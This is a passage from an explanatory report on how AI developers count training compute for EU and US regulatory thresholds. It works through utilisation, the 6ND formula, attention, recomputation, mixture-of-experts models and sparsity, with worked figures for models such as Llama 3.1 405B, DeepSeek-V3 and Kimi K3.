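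Meta measured its utilisation, so it could defend only a narrow range of the values in the table. Even 38% would be too low for the whole run. Erben and colleagues note that only about 5% of the training used very long texts, so the average should be close to 41% or slightly higher.

At 41% utilisation, the hardware-based count is 18% above the short formula's 3.8 × 10^25 and 11% above the 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues obtain from a more detailed calculation. Lost time could explain the difference. If the 30.84 million hours include interruptions, and the chips trained for 90% of that time, the count falls to 4.05 × 10^25, almost exactly the detailed figure. The match may be luck, since the model card does not specify whether the hours include idle time, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced the run's utilisation by only about 1%.

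### DeepSeek-V3

The number format matters more for DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek trained it with a mixture of 8-bit and higher-precision arithmetic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak speeds as H100s in these formats. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek left out earlier research and test runs. The Commission's guidelines allow developers to exclude such runs if they served only to inform the researchers.

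DeepSeek appears to have calculated the pre-training hours rather than timed them. It writes that each trillion tokens took 180,000 hours, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly 2.664 million. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, reports a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, which gives almost the same total. That leaves almost no time for breakdowns, so the hours probably exclude downtime. A utilisation figure averaged over idle time would be the wrong one to use with them.

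*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives a measured speed of 432 TFLOP/s per chip. This is a utilisation of 43.7% relative to the 16-bit peak, or 21.8% relative to the 8-bit peak. The table shows the compute counts a developer gets by combining these figures correctly and incorrectly.

| Peak speed | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 43.7%, measured against the 16-bit peak | 4.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
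| 8-bit | 21.8%, measured against the 8-bit peak | 4.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 8-bit | 43.7%, measured against the 16-bit peak | 8.7 × 10^24 | No, twice too high |
| 16-bit | 21.8%, measured against the 8-bit peak | 2.2 × 10^24 | No, half the right amount |

A developer can easily make the first mistake while following the advice to use the peak for its number format. It would look up 1,979 TFLOP/s and multiply by a published utilisation, without noticing that DeepSeek had calculated that utilisation against the 16-bit peak. The result would be close to the European threshold of 10^25, although the run was less than half that size.

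The opposite mistake matters more to a regulator, because a developer that trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would report 8 × 10^24 and would not notify the Commission. The guidelines do not permit this. The true amount is twice the reported one, far outside the 30% margin, and the formula does not allow dividing by one peak and multiplying by another. If the developer knows about the mismatch, the report is a false statement.

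Using the wrong peak also makes the Forum's shortcut unreliable. Chips can exceed their 16-bit peak when they calculate in 8-bit, so a count based on the 16-bit peak is not an upper limit. For DeepSeek-V3's hours, the full 16-bit peak gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, while the 8-bit peak gives a safe upper limit of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 was in fact well below the threshold, but a more efficient run with the same hours might exceed it, even though the 16-bit figure would seem to rule that out.

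DeepSeek also published a utilisation of 38.9% for the same run. The two figures differ in how they count attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. A language model compares each token only with the ones before it, so about half of the possible comparisons are unnecessary. The 43.7% figure includes all of them, while the 38.9% figure includes only the necessary half and gives 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Both conventions are common and the annex does not specify which to use, so a developer can lower its count by 11% by including only the necessary comparisons. The lower figure is easier to defend if the software skipped the unnecessary ones.

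### What can a developer expect before training?

Before training, the Commission accepts the developer's expected utilisation, and the published range leaves the developer considerable choice. For example, the longer of the two invented runs described earlier uses 5,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed, the run would perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Expected utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
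|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| 35% | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 1.6 × 10^25 |

The run crosses 10^25 at a utilisation of 38.6%. A developer that had never trained at this scale could defend an estimate of 35%, since it is within the healthy range that Pedersen and colleagues describe. If the true figure were 45%, the estimate would still be within the 30% margin. An estimate of 20% would be harder to defend, because an average that includes many small and badly tuned jobs is a poor guide to a run that will cost tens of millions of dollars.

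Researchers outside the companies have had to assume a figure too. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s per chip and the same utilisation, 60,000 chips would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, and about 38,000 would be enough for 10^26. The paper's estimate is consistent with a peak of around 630 TFLOP/s per chip. A reader who knows the utilisation but not the assumed peak speed cannot reproduce a count or tell whether it is high or low.

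Most large developers have much better evidence than a published range, because they have results from earlier models on the same chips and can test the new model. Nvidia's benchmark instructions for Llama 3.1 405B include a test of 50 training steps that took about 16 minutes, and a formula for converting time per step into utilisation. The last step took 12.8 seconds, but the average was almost 20 seconds, presumably because the first steps were slow. A developer that used the average to predict a run of several months would set its expected utilisation about a third too low.

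Meta built a tool to project training performance under different ways of dividing the work among its chips. Erben and colleagues write that organisations typically make such detailed projections to plan their use of chips. The projection is then the developer's best judgement, so a company that booked its chips on a plan assuming 44% utilisation can't tell the Commission that it expected 35%.

Long runs lose time to breakdowns that a short test doesn't show, so a developer that measured 44% utilization in a test and expects to lose a tenth of the time can fairly use 40% for the whole period. It should not also subtract the lost days from the hours, because that would count the same loss twice.

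### What does a log settle?

Once training is under way, the developer no longer has to assume a utilisation between 20% and 60%, a range that allowed a threefold difference before the run. Its software records how long each step takes, and the chips' counters show how heavily they were used. Multiplying the measured speed per chip by the total chip-hours gives the compute without needing a peak speed or a utilisation. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's measured 400 TFLOP/s per chip over 30.84 million chip-hours comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

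Utilisation can be measured precisely enough for a hardware-based count. When Pedersen and colleagues read the clock speed every 30 seconds instead of every second, the error over 50 minutes stayed below about a quarter of a percentage point, on a utilisation of around 55%. A developer that has a log like this and still reports a figure based on an assumed 35% knows that the figure is too low.

A developer working from a log still has to decide whether to subtract repeated operations and lost steps, and which convention to use for attention. These choices can change the count by 10% to 30%, and a regulator can check each one the developer writes down. Shared chips are more difficult to account for. Erben and colleagues point out that if the same chips trained one model and ran another at the same time, the chips' records don't separate the two. To exclude the second model's work, the developer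 would have to run that model on separate chips.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers keep utilisation logs for the entire run, along with the peak speed for the number format used. Because something fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, they suggest that regulators accept totals and averages instead of reading a separate log for every chip. This is practical, but an average can hide a mismatch between hours and utilisation unless the developer states which hours it covers. The Commission's annex does not mention logs.

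Heim and colleagues explain that when a developer rents chips, the cloud company knows from its billing data how many the developer had and for how long. That is enough to calculate an upper limit on compute by assuming the chips ran at peak speed. Measurements of power use and traffic between chips can narrow the estimate without revealing the developer's code or data to the cloud company. The developer could still argue about its utilisation, but it would find it hard to leave out chips or weeks of training that appear on an invoice.

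## What does the formula "six times parameters times tokens" leave out?

A developer that knows its model's design can estimate training compute with the formula 6ND instead of chip records. For a large dense model trained mostly on short texts, 6ND covers more than 90% of the necessary arithmetic. It misses much more when the texts are long, and it overcounts when part of the model is frozen (kept unchanged during training).

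### Where the six comes from

The forward pass takes two operations per parameter for every token, a multiplication and an addition.

The backward pass does two calculations for each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the pass can continue to the previous layer. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which is needed to adjust them. Each calculation takes two operations per parameter for each token, as the forward pass does, so the backward pass takes four. The two passes together take six, and multiplying by N parameters and D tokens gives 6ND.

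*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate in studying how language models improve with size, and the European Commission cites the paper for the formula.

Some researchers have used conventions that would give a smaller multiplier. *ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on an early language model, assumes that the backward pass takes as much compute as the forward pass, which would give 4ND. Others count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, because chips can do both in a single instruction, which gives 3ND. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of models, converts such figures to count the multiplication and addition separately, because chip makers usually do so when they state peak speeds.

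Neither convention fits the EU rules. If the true amount is 6ND, it is 50% above a report of 4ND and double a report of 3ND, and both gaps exceed the Commission's 30% margin. A developer that used 3ND would also notice that its hardware-based count was about twice as high.

### What the formula misses

The table gives the main omissions, with their size as a percentage of 6ND.

| Work left out | Size | EU guidelines | Frontier Model Forum |
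|---|---|---|---|
| Attention between tokens | Llama 3.1 405B: 4% on texts of 8,192 tokens, 67% on texts of 131,072 | Treated as negligible in "large" dense models | Not named |
| Output layer, if N excludes it | Llama 3.1 405B: 0.5% | Included in N | Not named |
| Normalisation and similar steps | Under 0.01% | Not named | Can be ignored |
| Optimiser | Under 0.001% | Not named | Not named |
| Extra prediction heads | DeepSeek-V3: about 4% | Not named | Not named |
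| Recomputed activations | About 2% to 33% | Optional | Excluded |

The Frontier Model Forum gives only examples of what developers can ignore, so developers could also leave out other work, up to an overall limit of 5%.

### Attention

For most models, the largest omission is the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with one another. These comparisons use no parameters, so a formula based on the number of parameters doesn't count them.

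Suppose the model represents each token as d numbers (d is the model's width) and the text is n tokens long. In each layer, comparing a token with one earlier token takes about 2d operations, and mixing in information from it takes another 2d. A token has n/2 earlier tokens on average, so attention takes about 4d × n/2 = 2dn operations per token per layer in the forward pass. The backward pass takes twice as many, for a total of 6dn.

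A layer of the standard shape has about 12d² parameters, so the short formula gives it 6 × 12d² = 72d² operations per token. The ratio of the two is:

attention ÷ 6ND = 6nd ÷ 72d² = n ÷ 12d

Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. On texts of 8,192 tokens, attention therefore adds 8,192 ÷ (12 × 16,384), or about 4%. On texts of 131,072 tokens it adds 67%.

Attention accounts for the gap between the short formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the whole run and the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP that Erben and colleagues calculated in more detail. It adds 4.2% to the compute for 95% of the tokens and 67% for the 5% in very long texts. The average addition is 7.3%, which raises 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.08 × 10^25 FLOP. The short formula's estimate for this run is well within the Commission's margin but misses the Forum's 5% standard.

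Developers count attention operations in different ways. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows the convention in Google's PaLM paper, which counts 12nd operations per layer instead of 6nd. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) suggests that two other papers reached the doubled figure because they ignored that each token attends only to earlier ones. With the doubled figure, attention would add about 15% to the Llama run, for a total of 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

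*From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) also reaches 6nd, but by a different route. It counts comparisons between each token and the whole text, and leaves out the mixing. Leaving out the mixing halves the result and counting the whole text doubles it, so the two simplifications cancel out.

The developer must also decide which length to use for n. Developers often pack several short documents into one long text to use the chips efficiently. If the software prevents tokens in one document from attending to another, the attention compute needed depends on the length of each document. Four equal documents packed into a text of 8,192 tokens need only a quarter of the attention compute of a single document that long, so attention would add 1% instead of 4% for Llama 3.1 405B.

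Attention exceeds 30% of 6ND when the average text is longer than about 3.6 times the model's width. That is about 59,000 tokens for a width of 16,384 and about 29,000 for a width of 8,192. Erben and colleagues advise using a more detailed formula when training is mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more. At that length, 6ND is already outside the Commission's 30% margin for both widths.

Developers usually have the information for the correction. The measuring tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, uses the text length, number of layers and attention head size to estimate a model's operations per token.

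### The test for using the short formula

In its footnote on which dense models are large enough for 6ND, the Commission mistakenly compares one-twelfth of the text length with the number of parameters instead of the model's width, which Kaplan and colleagues use.

The width test follows from the ratio n ÷ 12d. If the width is one-twelfth of the text length, attention takes as many operations as everything in 6ND, so the width has to be many times larger before attention is negligible. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the attention term because most of their models were far wider than one-twelfth of the text length, which is about 85 for texts of 1,024 tokens.

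Almost every model passes the Commission's test, even when attention is far from negligible. For example, *Resolving Discrepancies* describes a model with 612 million parameters, 26 layers and a width of 1,312, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. The table shows how much compute attention would add if the same design were trained on longer texts.

| Text length (tokens) | One-twelfth of the length | Attention as a share of 6ND | Width test | Commission's test |
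|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 171 | 11% | Passes | Passes |
| 8,192 | 683 | 46% | Passes narrowly | Passes |
| 32,768 | 2,731 | 183% | Fails | Passes |
| 131,072 | 10,923 | 731% | Fails | Passes |

On texts of 131,072 tokens, the true count would be more than eight times 6ND. The model would still pass the Commission's test, with 56,000 times as many parameters as required. It would fail only if the texts were longer than about 7 billion tokens.

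Suppose a developer trained this model on 20 trillion tokens, all in texts of 32,768 tokens each. The short formula gives 7.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Including attention gives 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice the threshold.

Training a model entirely on such long texts is expensive, so few developers would do it. But the error can also be too large in a more ordinary run. If a developer used texts of 4,096 tokens for 95% of training and texts of 32,768 tokens for the rest, attention would add 31%, just outside the margin.

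Researchers who work with small models know about this problem. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) keeps the attention term because it is too large to ignore in the small models it studies, and *From Bytes to Ideas* notes that attention can require more arithmetic than everything else combined at small scale.

The omission can also make a run above the 10^25 FLOP threshold appear to fall below it, but only if the developer does most of the training on very long texts. For a model with a width of 8,192 and texts of 131,072 tokens, the true count is about 2.3 times 6ND. A run that the short formula puts at 5 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^25.

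The 30% margin still applies to a developer that passes the test, and the Commission approves the formula only for "some" large dense models. A developer that has calculated the attention term and found it large can't honestly report 6ND. But the footnote says that passing the test "ensures" that this term is negligible, so a developer that relied on the footnote without checking would have a good defence against a charge of negligence.

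### Embeddings and the output layer

A language model starts with a table, called the embedding, that holds a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The computer looks up the right row, which requires no multiplication, and Epoch AI counts this as zero operations. The output layer multiplies the model's result by a table of the same size to score every possible next token, which takes the usual six operations per parameter.

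6ND slightly overestimates compute if the parameter count N includes both the input embedding and output tables, because looking up an embedding takes almost no arithmetic. It underestimates compute if N excludes both, because the output layer performs a matrix multiplication for each token. In Llama 3.1 405B, each table has about 2.1 billion parameters, so either error is about 0.5%.

The error is larger in small models, whose tables make up more of the total. *Resolving Discrepancies* found that leaving out the output layer lowered the count by 8% for a model with 902 million parameters and by 94% for one with 5 million.

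The Commission defines N as the total number of parameters, which includes the embedding tables. However, its footnote describes 6ND as the "non-embedding compute", and Kaplan and colleagues exclude the tables from N because they found clearer patterns without them. A developer could cite either the footnote or Kaplan and colleagues to justify using the smaller parameter count.

One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose a model of this size had a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a width of 1,024, and used the same embedding table for input and output, as many small models do. The table would hold 26% of the parameters. Leaving it out would lower the count to 9.6 × 10^22, below the threshold. This would be an error, because the output layer uses the table in its calculations. Even before adding attention,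 the true amount would be 34% above the reported one, so the report would be outside the margin.

### Normalisation, the optimiser and extra prediction heads

Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a layer to keep them in a stable range. It takes a few operations for each number, whereas the main calculations combine each number with thousands of parameters. If a layer of Llama 3.1 405B used ten operations to normalise each of its 16,384 numbers, that would be about 164,000 operations per token in the forward pass, compared with about 6.4 billion for the layer's main calculations. Erben and colleagues agree that developers can leave such steps out of an architecture-based count, though a hardware-based count includes them by default.

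The optimiser adjusts the parameters after the backward pass. Adam, a common one, takes perhaps 15 operations per parameter, but it runs once for each batch of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of about 524,000 tokens, for which the forward and backward passes take more than 3 million operations per parameter. Some newer optimisers do more work at each step, but they also spread it over the whole batch.

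Extra prediction heads add training compute. Most language models learn to predict only the next token, but DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 to predict the one after that as well. This needed an extra layer and a second use of the output layer for each token, which together add about 4% to the compute. Users can remove the extra layer from the finished model, so the model's advertised size usually excludes it.

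In the EU, a developer should count this work because its purpose is to make the main model more capable. Leaving it out causes an error that fits within the 30% margin but uses up most of the Forum's 5%.

### Recomputed activations

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory. A developer can instead store only some and recalculate the rest during the backward pass.

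Full recomputation repeats the whole forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter per token. The chips then perform about 8ND operations instead of 6ND, or 33% more. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports the effect on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model. The forward and backward passes together took 19.6 milliseconds without recomputation and 27.2 with it. This 39% increase exceeds the expected 33% because an optimisation that speeds up the ordinary backward pass helps less when the chips also have to recompute.

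The same researchers developed a method that adds fewer operations by repeating only the parts of attention that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it reduces activation memory by 70% and adds only 2.7% to the operations. For a model with 530 billion parameters, it reduces activation memory by 65% and adds 1.6%.

The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation because it only saves memory. If developers had to count it, two companies could train identical models on identical data and report compute figures a third apart.

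The European Commission makes excluding recomputation optional, so a developer that used full recomputation can report either 6ND or 8ND. A developer near the threshold would choose 6ND. A regulator can check the exclusion if the developer documents which layers it recomputed.

California and New York have no rule on recomputation, so whether a developer counts it could decide whether their laws apply. If 6ND is 8.0 × 10^25 and the developer used full recomputation, its chips performed about 1.07 × 10^26 operations, which is above both states' threshold. The developer could argue that the lower figure measures the training and that the extra operations only reflect how its software managed memory.

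### Frozen parameters

Developers often take a trained model and adjust only part of it, for example when they add image recognition to a language model. The frozen parameters still take part in the calculations, but the computer doesn't have to work out how to adjust them. This saves two of the six operations. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations for each frozen parameter:

(2 × trainable parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D

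The count falls to two if all the frozen layers come before the first trainable one. The backward pass can then stop before it reaches them, so they are used only in the forward pass.

Suppose a developer adds 5 billion trainable parameters to a frozen model with 100 billion, and trains the result on 1 trillion tokens.

| Method | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Six operations for every parameter | 6.3 × 10^23 |
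| Four for frozen parameters | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| Two for frozen parameters | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Trainable parameters only | 3.0 × 10^22 |

Either the second or the third row is correct, depending on where the trainable parameters are. The first row overstates the compute. The last row is wrong even under the narrower EU definition, because the parameter updates depend on calculations that run through the frozen part of the model.

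Frozen parameters matter most to companies that modify another company's model. According to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, such a company is likely to take on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. It reaches that threshold after processing a third as many tokens as the original run if it trains every parameter, but half as many as the original run if it freezes almost all of them, because each frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six.

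### One-bit models and integer arithmetic

Developers can store parameters with very few bits to save memory and energy. In BitNet, an experimental design, most parameters can only be 1 or −1. Erben and colleagues suggest that the multiplier for such a model could fall from six to 0.16. They compare the energy needed for one multiplication and one addition, which is 7.66 picojoules with 16-bit numbers and 0.20 with BitNet. That is about 38 times less, so they divide six by 38.

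This calculation measures energy rather than operations. An addition that uses less energy still counts as one operation, and elsewhere in the same study Erben and colleagues recommend counting all operations equally, whatever their precision. They also describe the 0.16 figure as an estimate for running a BitNet model, although they start from six, the multiplier for training.

One-bit parameters do save some operations. Multiplying by 1 or −1 only keeps or reverses a number's sign, so the computer needs an addition but no multiplication. This could reduce the forward pass from two operations per parameter to one, and likewise the half of the backward pass that uses the parameters. The other half, which calculates the adjustments, still multiplies ordinary numbers and takes two. The total would be 4ND, which is 25 times 0.16ND.

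For a model with 400 billion one-bit parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, 6ND gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and 4ND gives 2.4 × 10^25. Both are above the EU threshold for systemic risk. 0.16ND gives 9.6 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold. A developer could defend 4ND if its chips skipped the multiplications, but not 0.16ND, because the Commission requires developers to count all operations equally.

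The EU's AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations, while California and New York also count integer (whole-number) operations. A developer that trained partly with integers could argue that those operations don't count in the EU. The Commission's rule that operations count equally "independently of floating-point precision" doesn't clearly settle this, because it may cover only floating-point formats. The Frontier Model Forum mentions both types of arithmetic and recommends counting any numerical operation the same.

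The argument follows the wording of the Act, which the Commission's guidelines can't change. But accepting it would defeat the purpose of the threshold, because using whole numbers in the calculations doesn't make a model less capable. The loophole has had little practical effect so far, since the large training runs that developers have described publicly, including those for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, used floating-point formats for their main calculations.

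## How are models that use only some of their parameters counted?

The formula 6ND counts every parameter as if it processed every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a small part of the network, so a developer that put the total number of parameters into the formula could overstate its compute more than thirtyfold. Using only the active parameters, those that process a given token, gives a figure close to the number of operations the chips perform.

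### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Besides attention, each layer of an ordinary language model has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of most layers with many smaller networks, called experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, such a layer in DeepSeek-V3 handles a token in four steps:

1. A small network called the router calculates a score for every expert.
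2. The router sends the token to the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. The layer adds up those experts' outputs, giving more weight to the ones with higher scores.
4. It also adds the output of a shared expert, which processes every token.

*DeepSeek V4* (2026), an independent summary of DeepSeek's designs, reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts in each of these layers. Each expert therefore processes one token in 32 on average. To keep the load even, the training software adjusts the router after each step, making it slightly less likely to pick overloaded experts and slightly more likely to pick underused ones.

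Only the parameters used for each token are counted, even though every expert is trained over the whole run, because each multiplication involves one parameter and one token. If an expert processes a thirty-second of the tokens, each of its parameters takes part in a thirty-second of the multiplications it would in a dense model. The optimiser adjusts every parameter, but with batches as large as those of Kaplan and colleagues, this would add less than 0.01% to DeepSeek-V3's total.

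### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

- Active parameters: 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Total parameters: 6 × 6.71 × 10^11 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The first figure is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the second is six times that threshold.

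The higher figure is impossible because DeepSeek's chips, even at their full 8-bit peak speed, could have performed only 2.0 × 10^25 operations in the hours the company reported.

The lower figure agrees well with an estimate based on hardware utilisation. DeepSeek's two published utilisation figures, 43.7% and 38.9%, differ by 4.8 percentage points because only the higher one includes the unnecessary half of the attention computation. The necessary half should be about the same size. Subtracting it from 38.9% leaves 34.1%, or 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within about 3% of the count from active parameters. Attention therefore adds roughly 14% to 6ND for this model.

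The European Commission's annex also implies that developers should count only active parameters. Its short formula uses the total number of parameters but covers only dense models. Under its general method, a developer counts the operations in each pass, and experts that are not used in a pass perform none. Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend counting only active parameters. A developer that applied the short formula to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a dense model, would report 18 times the correct amount of compute, far outside the 30% margin.

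One objection to counting only the active parameters is that idle ones still make a model more capable. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, writes in the model card for *Kimi K3* that its new design, which includes sparser use of experts, is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's at turning scale into performance. A developer can therefore gain capability without adding much to its operation count. This is a weakness of training compute as a measure of capability, but the laws set their thresholds in operations, and counting operations that no chip performed would not correct that weakness.

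### What counts as active?

Developers usually publish a single figure for active parameters and seldom explain what it includes. The model card for Kimi K3 has enough detail to break the figure down. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. In 92 of its 93 layers, a router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two shared experts process every token.

Each routed expert takes 3,584 numbers as input and has an inner width of 3,072. This kind of expert usually has three tables of parameters, which would give it about 33 million parameters. Sixteen experts in each of 92 layers would have about 49 billion in total. Applied Compute, which has run further training on Kimi K3, also puts the active parameters stored in low precision, the format used for the experts, at about 49 billion.

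| Item | Size relative to Kimi K3's active parameters | Should the developer count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts that process the token | 47% | Yes |
| Shared experts | 6% to 12%, depending on their width | Yes |
| Router | 0.6% | Yes |
| Input embedding table | 1.1% | No |
| Empty places in experts, with 25% spare capacity | Adds 12% | Probably not |
| Tokens that skip a full expert, at 5% of assignments | Subtracts 2% | No |

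The last two rows are hypothetical cases for a model with Kimi K3's proportions.

A developer can make a much larger mistake by multiplying the total number of parameters by the share of experts in use. The result is too low because attention, shared experts and the output layer process every token. For Kimi K3, this method gives 2.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 896, or 50 billion, less than half the correct number. For DeepSeek-V3, it gives 21 billion instead of 37 billion. Both errors exceed the Commission's margin.

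The router is small, but all of it is active, because it has to score every expert before choosing any.

Some training software gives each expert a fixed number of places for tokens in each batch. If the router sends an expert too many tokens, the extra ones skip it, which engineers call dropping. If it sends too few, the software fills the empty places with zeros, which the chips process like ordinary tokens. DeepSeek avoided dropping any tokens by keeping the load balanced across experts.

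The Commission's annex does not mention empty places. Processing them adds nothing to a model's capabilities, so a developer has a good argument for leaving them out, as it may do with repeated operations. A hardware-based count includes them unless the developer subtracts them.

The number of experts can also vary by token, with the router sending difficult tokens to more experts than easy ones. The developer should then use the average over the whole run, which it can calculate from the router's records. Suppose a model like Kimi K3 used from 8 to 24 experts per token and averaged 16. Using the minimum instead of the average would lower the active parameters from 104 billion to about 80 billion. The true compute would be just over 30% above the reported figure, slightly outside the margin. Before training, the developer can only estimate the average, so a low figure is easier to defend.

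### Parameters set to zero

Developers can also make a model sparse by setting individual parameters to zero. Nvidia's sparse peak speeds, for example, apply when two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero.

Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero parameters, which halves N. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) recommend counting every operation the hardware carries out, including multiplications by zero. They argue that narrow definitions let developers game the count.

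The two approaches treat idle experts the same way, because no chip performs their arithmetic, but they give different counts when a parameter is zero and the chip multiplies by it anyway.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters, half of them zero, on 15 trillion tokens.

| What the developer counts | Formula | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Every operation, including multiplications by zero | 6ND | 1.8 × 10^25 |
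| Operations left if chips skip zeros wherever they multiply by parameters | 4ND | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Six operations for each non-zero parameter | 3ND | 9.0 × 10^24 |

The middle figure is higher than the lowest because parameters that are zero don't reduce the computation in the half of the backward pass that calculates the adjustments. The lowest figure, the only one below the European threshold, is accurate only if the software also skips calculating adjustments for those parameters.

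Erben and colleagues' advice can also produce two different counts for the same run. For a hardware-based count, they suggest using the chip's sparse peak speed, which includes multiplications that the chip skips. Multiplying that speed by a utilisation that also includes them gives the 6ND figure, twice the result of their rule for architecture-based counts. In their annex, they suggest adjusting the utilisation instead, which would remove the difference if the adjusted utilisation covered only operations that the chip performed.

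Counting only non-zero operations has the advantage that two developers with identical models would report the same figure, whatever their software. But zeros are common in training. For example, a technique called dropout sets randomly chosen intermediate results to zero at each step. If developers were allowed to subtract every multiplication by zero, they could lower their counts by an amount that ordinary training logs don't record.

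Casper and colleagues' rule is easier to check, but it also counts repeated operations, which the EU lets developers leave out. A European developer could reasonably compromise by subtracting only the operations on zeros that its chips actually skipped, and documenting how the software skipped them.

### Sparse attention

Sparse attention saves arithmetic on long texts by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its newer models, describes two mechanisms that work in different layers:

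- Compressed sparse attention merges earlier tokens into shorter entries, one for every four tokens. A selector then picks the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 of them.
- Heavily compressed attention merges 128 tokens into each entry and uses all the entries.

In a text of 131,072 tokens, a token has 65,536 earlier tokens on average. The first mechanism compares it with at most 1,024 entries and the second with about 512, plus a small number of recent tokens. A developer that added the usual term for full attention would therefore greatly overstate the compute. However, the selector has to score about 16,000 entries before choosing, and the developer should count that work too.

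DeepSeek reports that its larger new model, V4-Pro, needs 27% as many operations per token as an earlier model, V3.2, when the text is a million tokens long. A developer can't use this percentage to reduce a training count, because it describes a finished model generating text. DeepSeek also measured it in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", a unit that adjusts for number format, which a European count may not do.

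In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi K3 instead uses a form of attention that keeps a running summary of the text. The work per token in those layers does not grow with the text's length, so the correction for long texts applies only to the other 24. If a developer trains with full attention first and later switches to a form that needs less compute, it has to calculate the compute for each phase separately.

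### Recent open models

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published parameter and token counts for several models. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports the figures for Kimi K3's predecessor.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | 6ND, active (FLOP) | 6ND, total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
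| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but its training compute is only a quarter as large when estimated with 6ND using active parameters. If total parameters were used instead, it would appear to exceed both the American threshold of 10^26 and the European one.

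The correct count for V4-Pro is 3% below the European threshold of 10^25, and the short formula is not precise enough to show whether the model exceeds it. The published parameter and token counts are rounded, which could move the result by about 2.5% either way. DeepSeek also trained V4-Pro to predict an extra token, as it did with V3. If that again added about 4%, the count would rise to 1.01 × 10^25. Leaving out the input embedding table might lower the count by 2%, but including attention and post-training would raise it, so the model's full training compute is probably above the threshold.

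For other recent models, the number of active parameters is public but the number of training tokens is harder to find. EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026) gives the parameter figures for Amazon's first open model, and Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives them for Mistral Large 3. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 23 billion active parameters. The table shows how many training tokens would bring each model to the European threshold under 6ND.

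| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion |
| Amazon Ergo | 55 billion | 30 trillion |
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion | 41 trillion |
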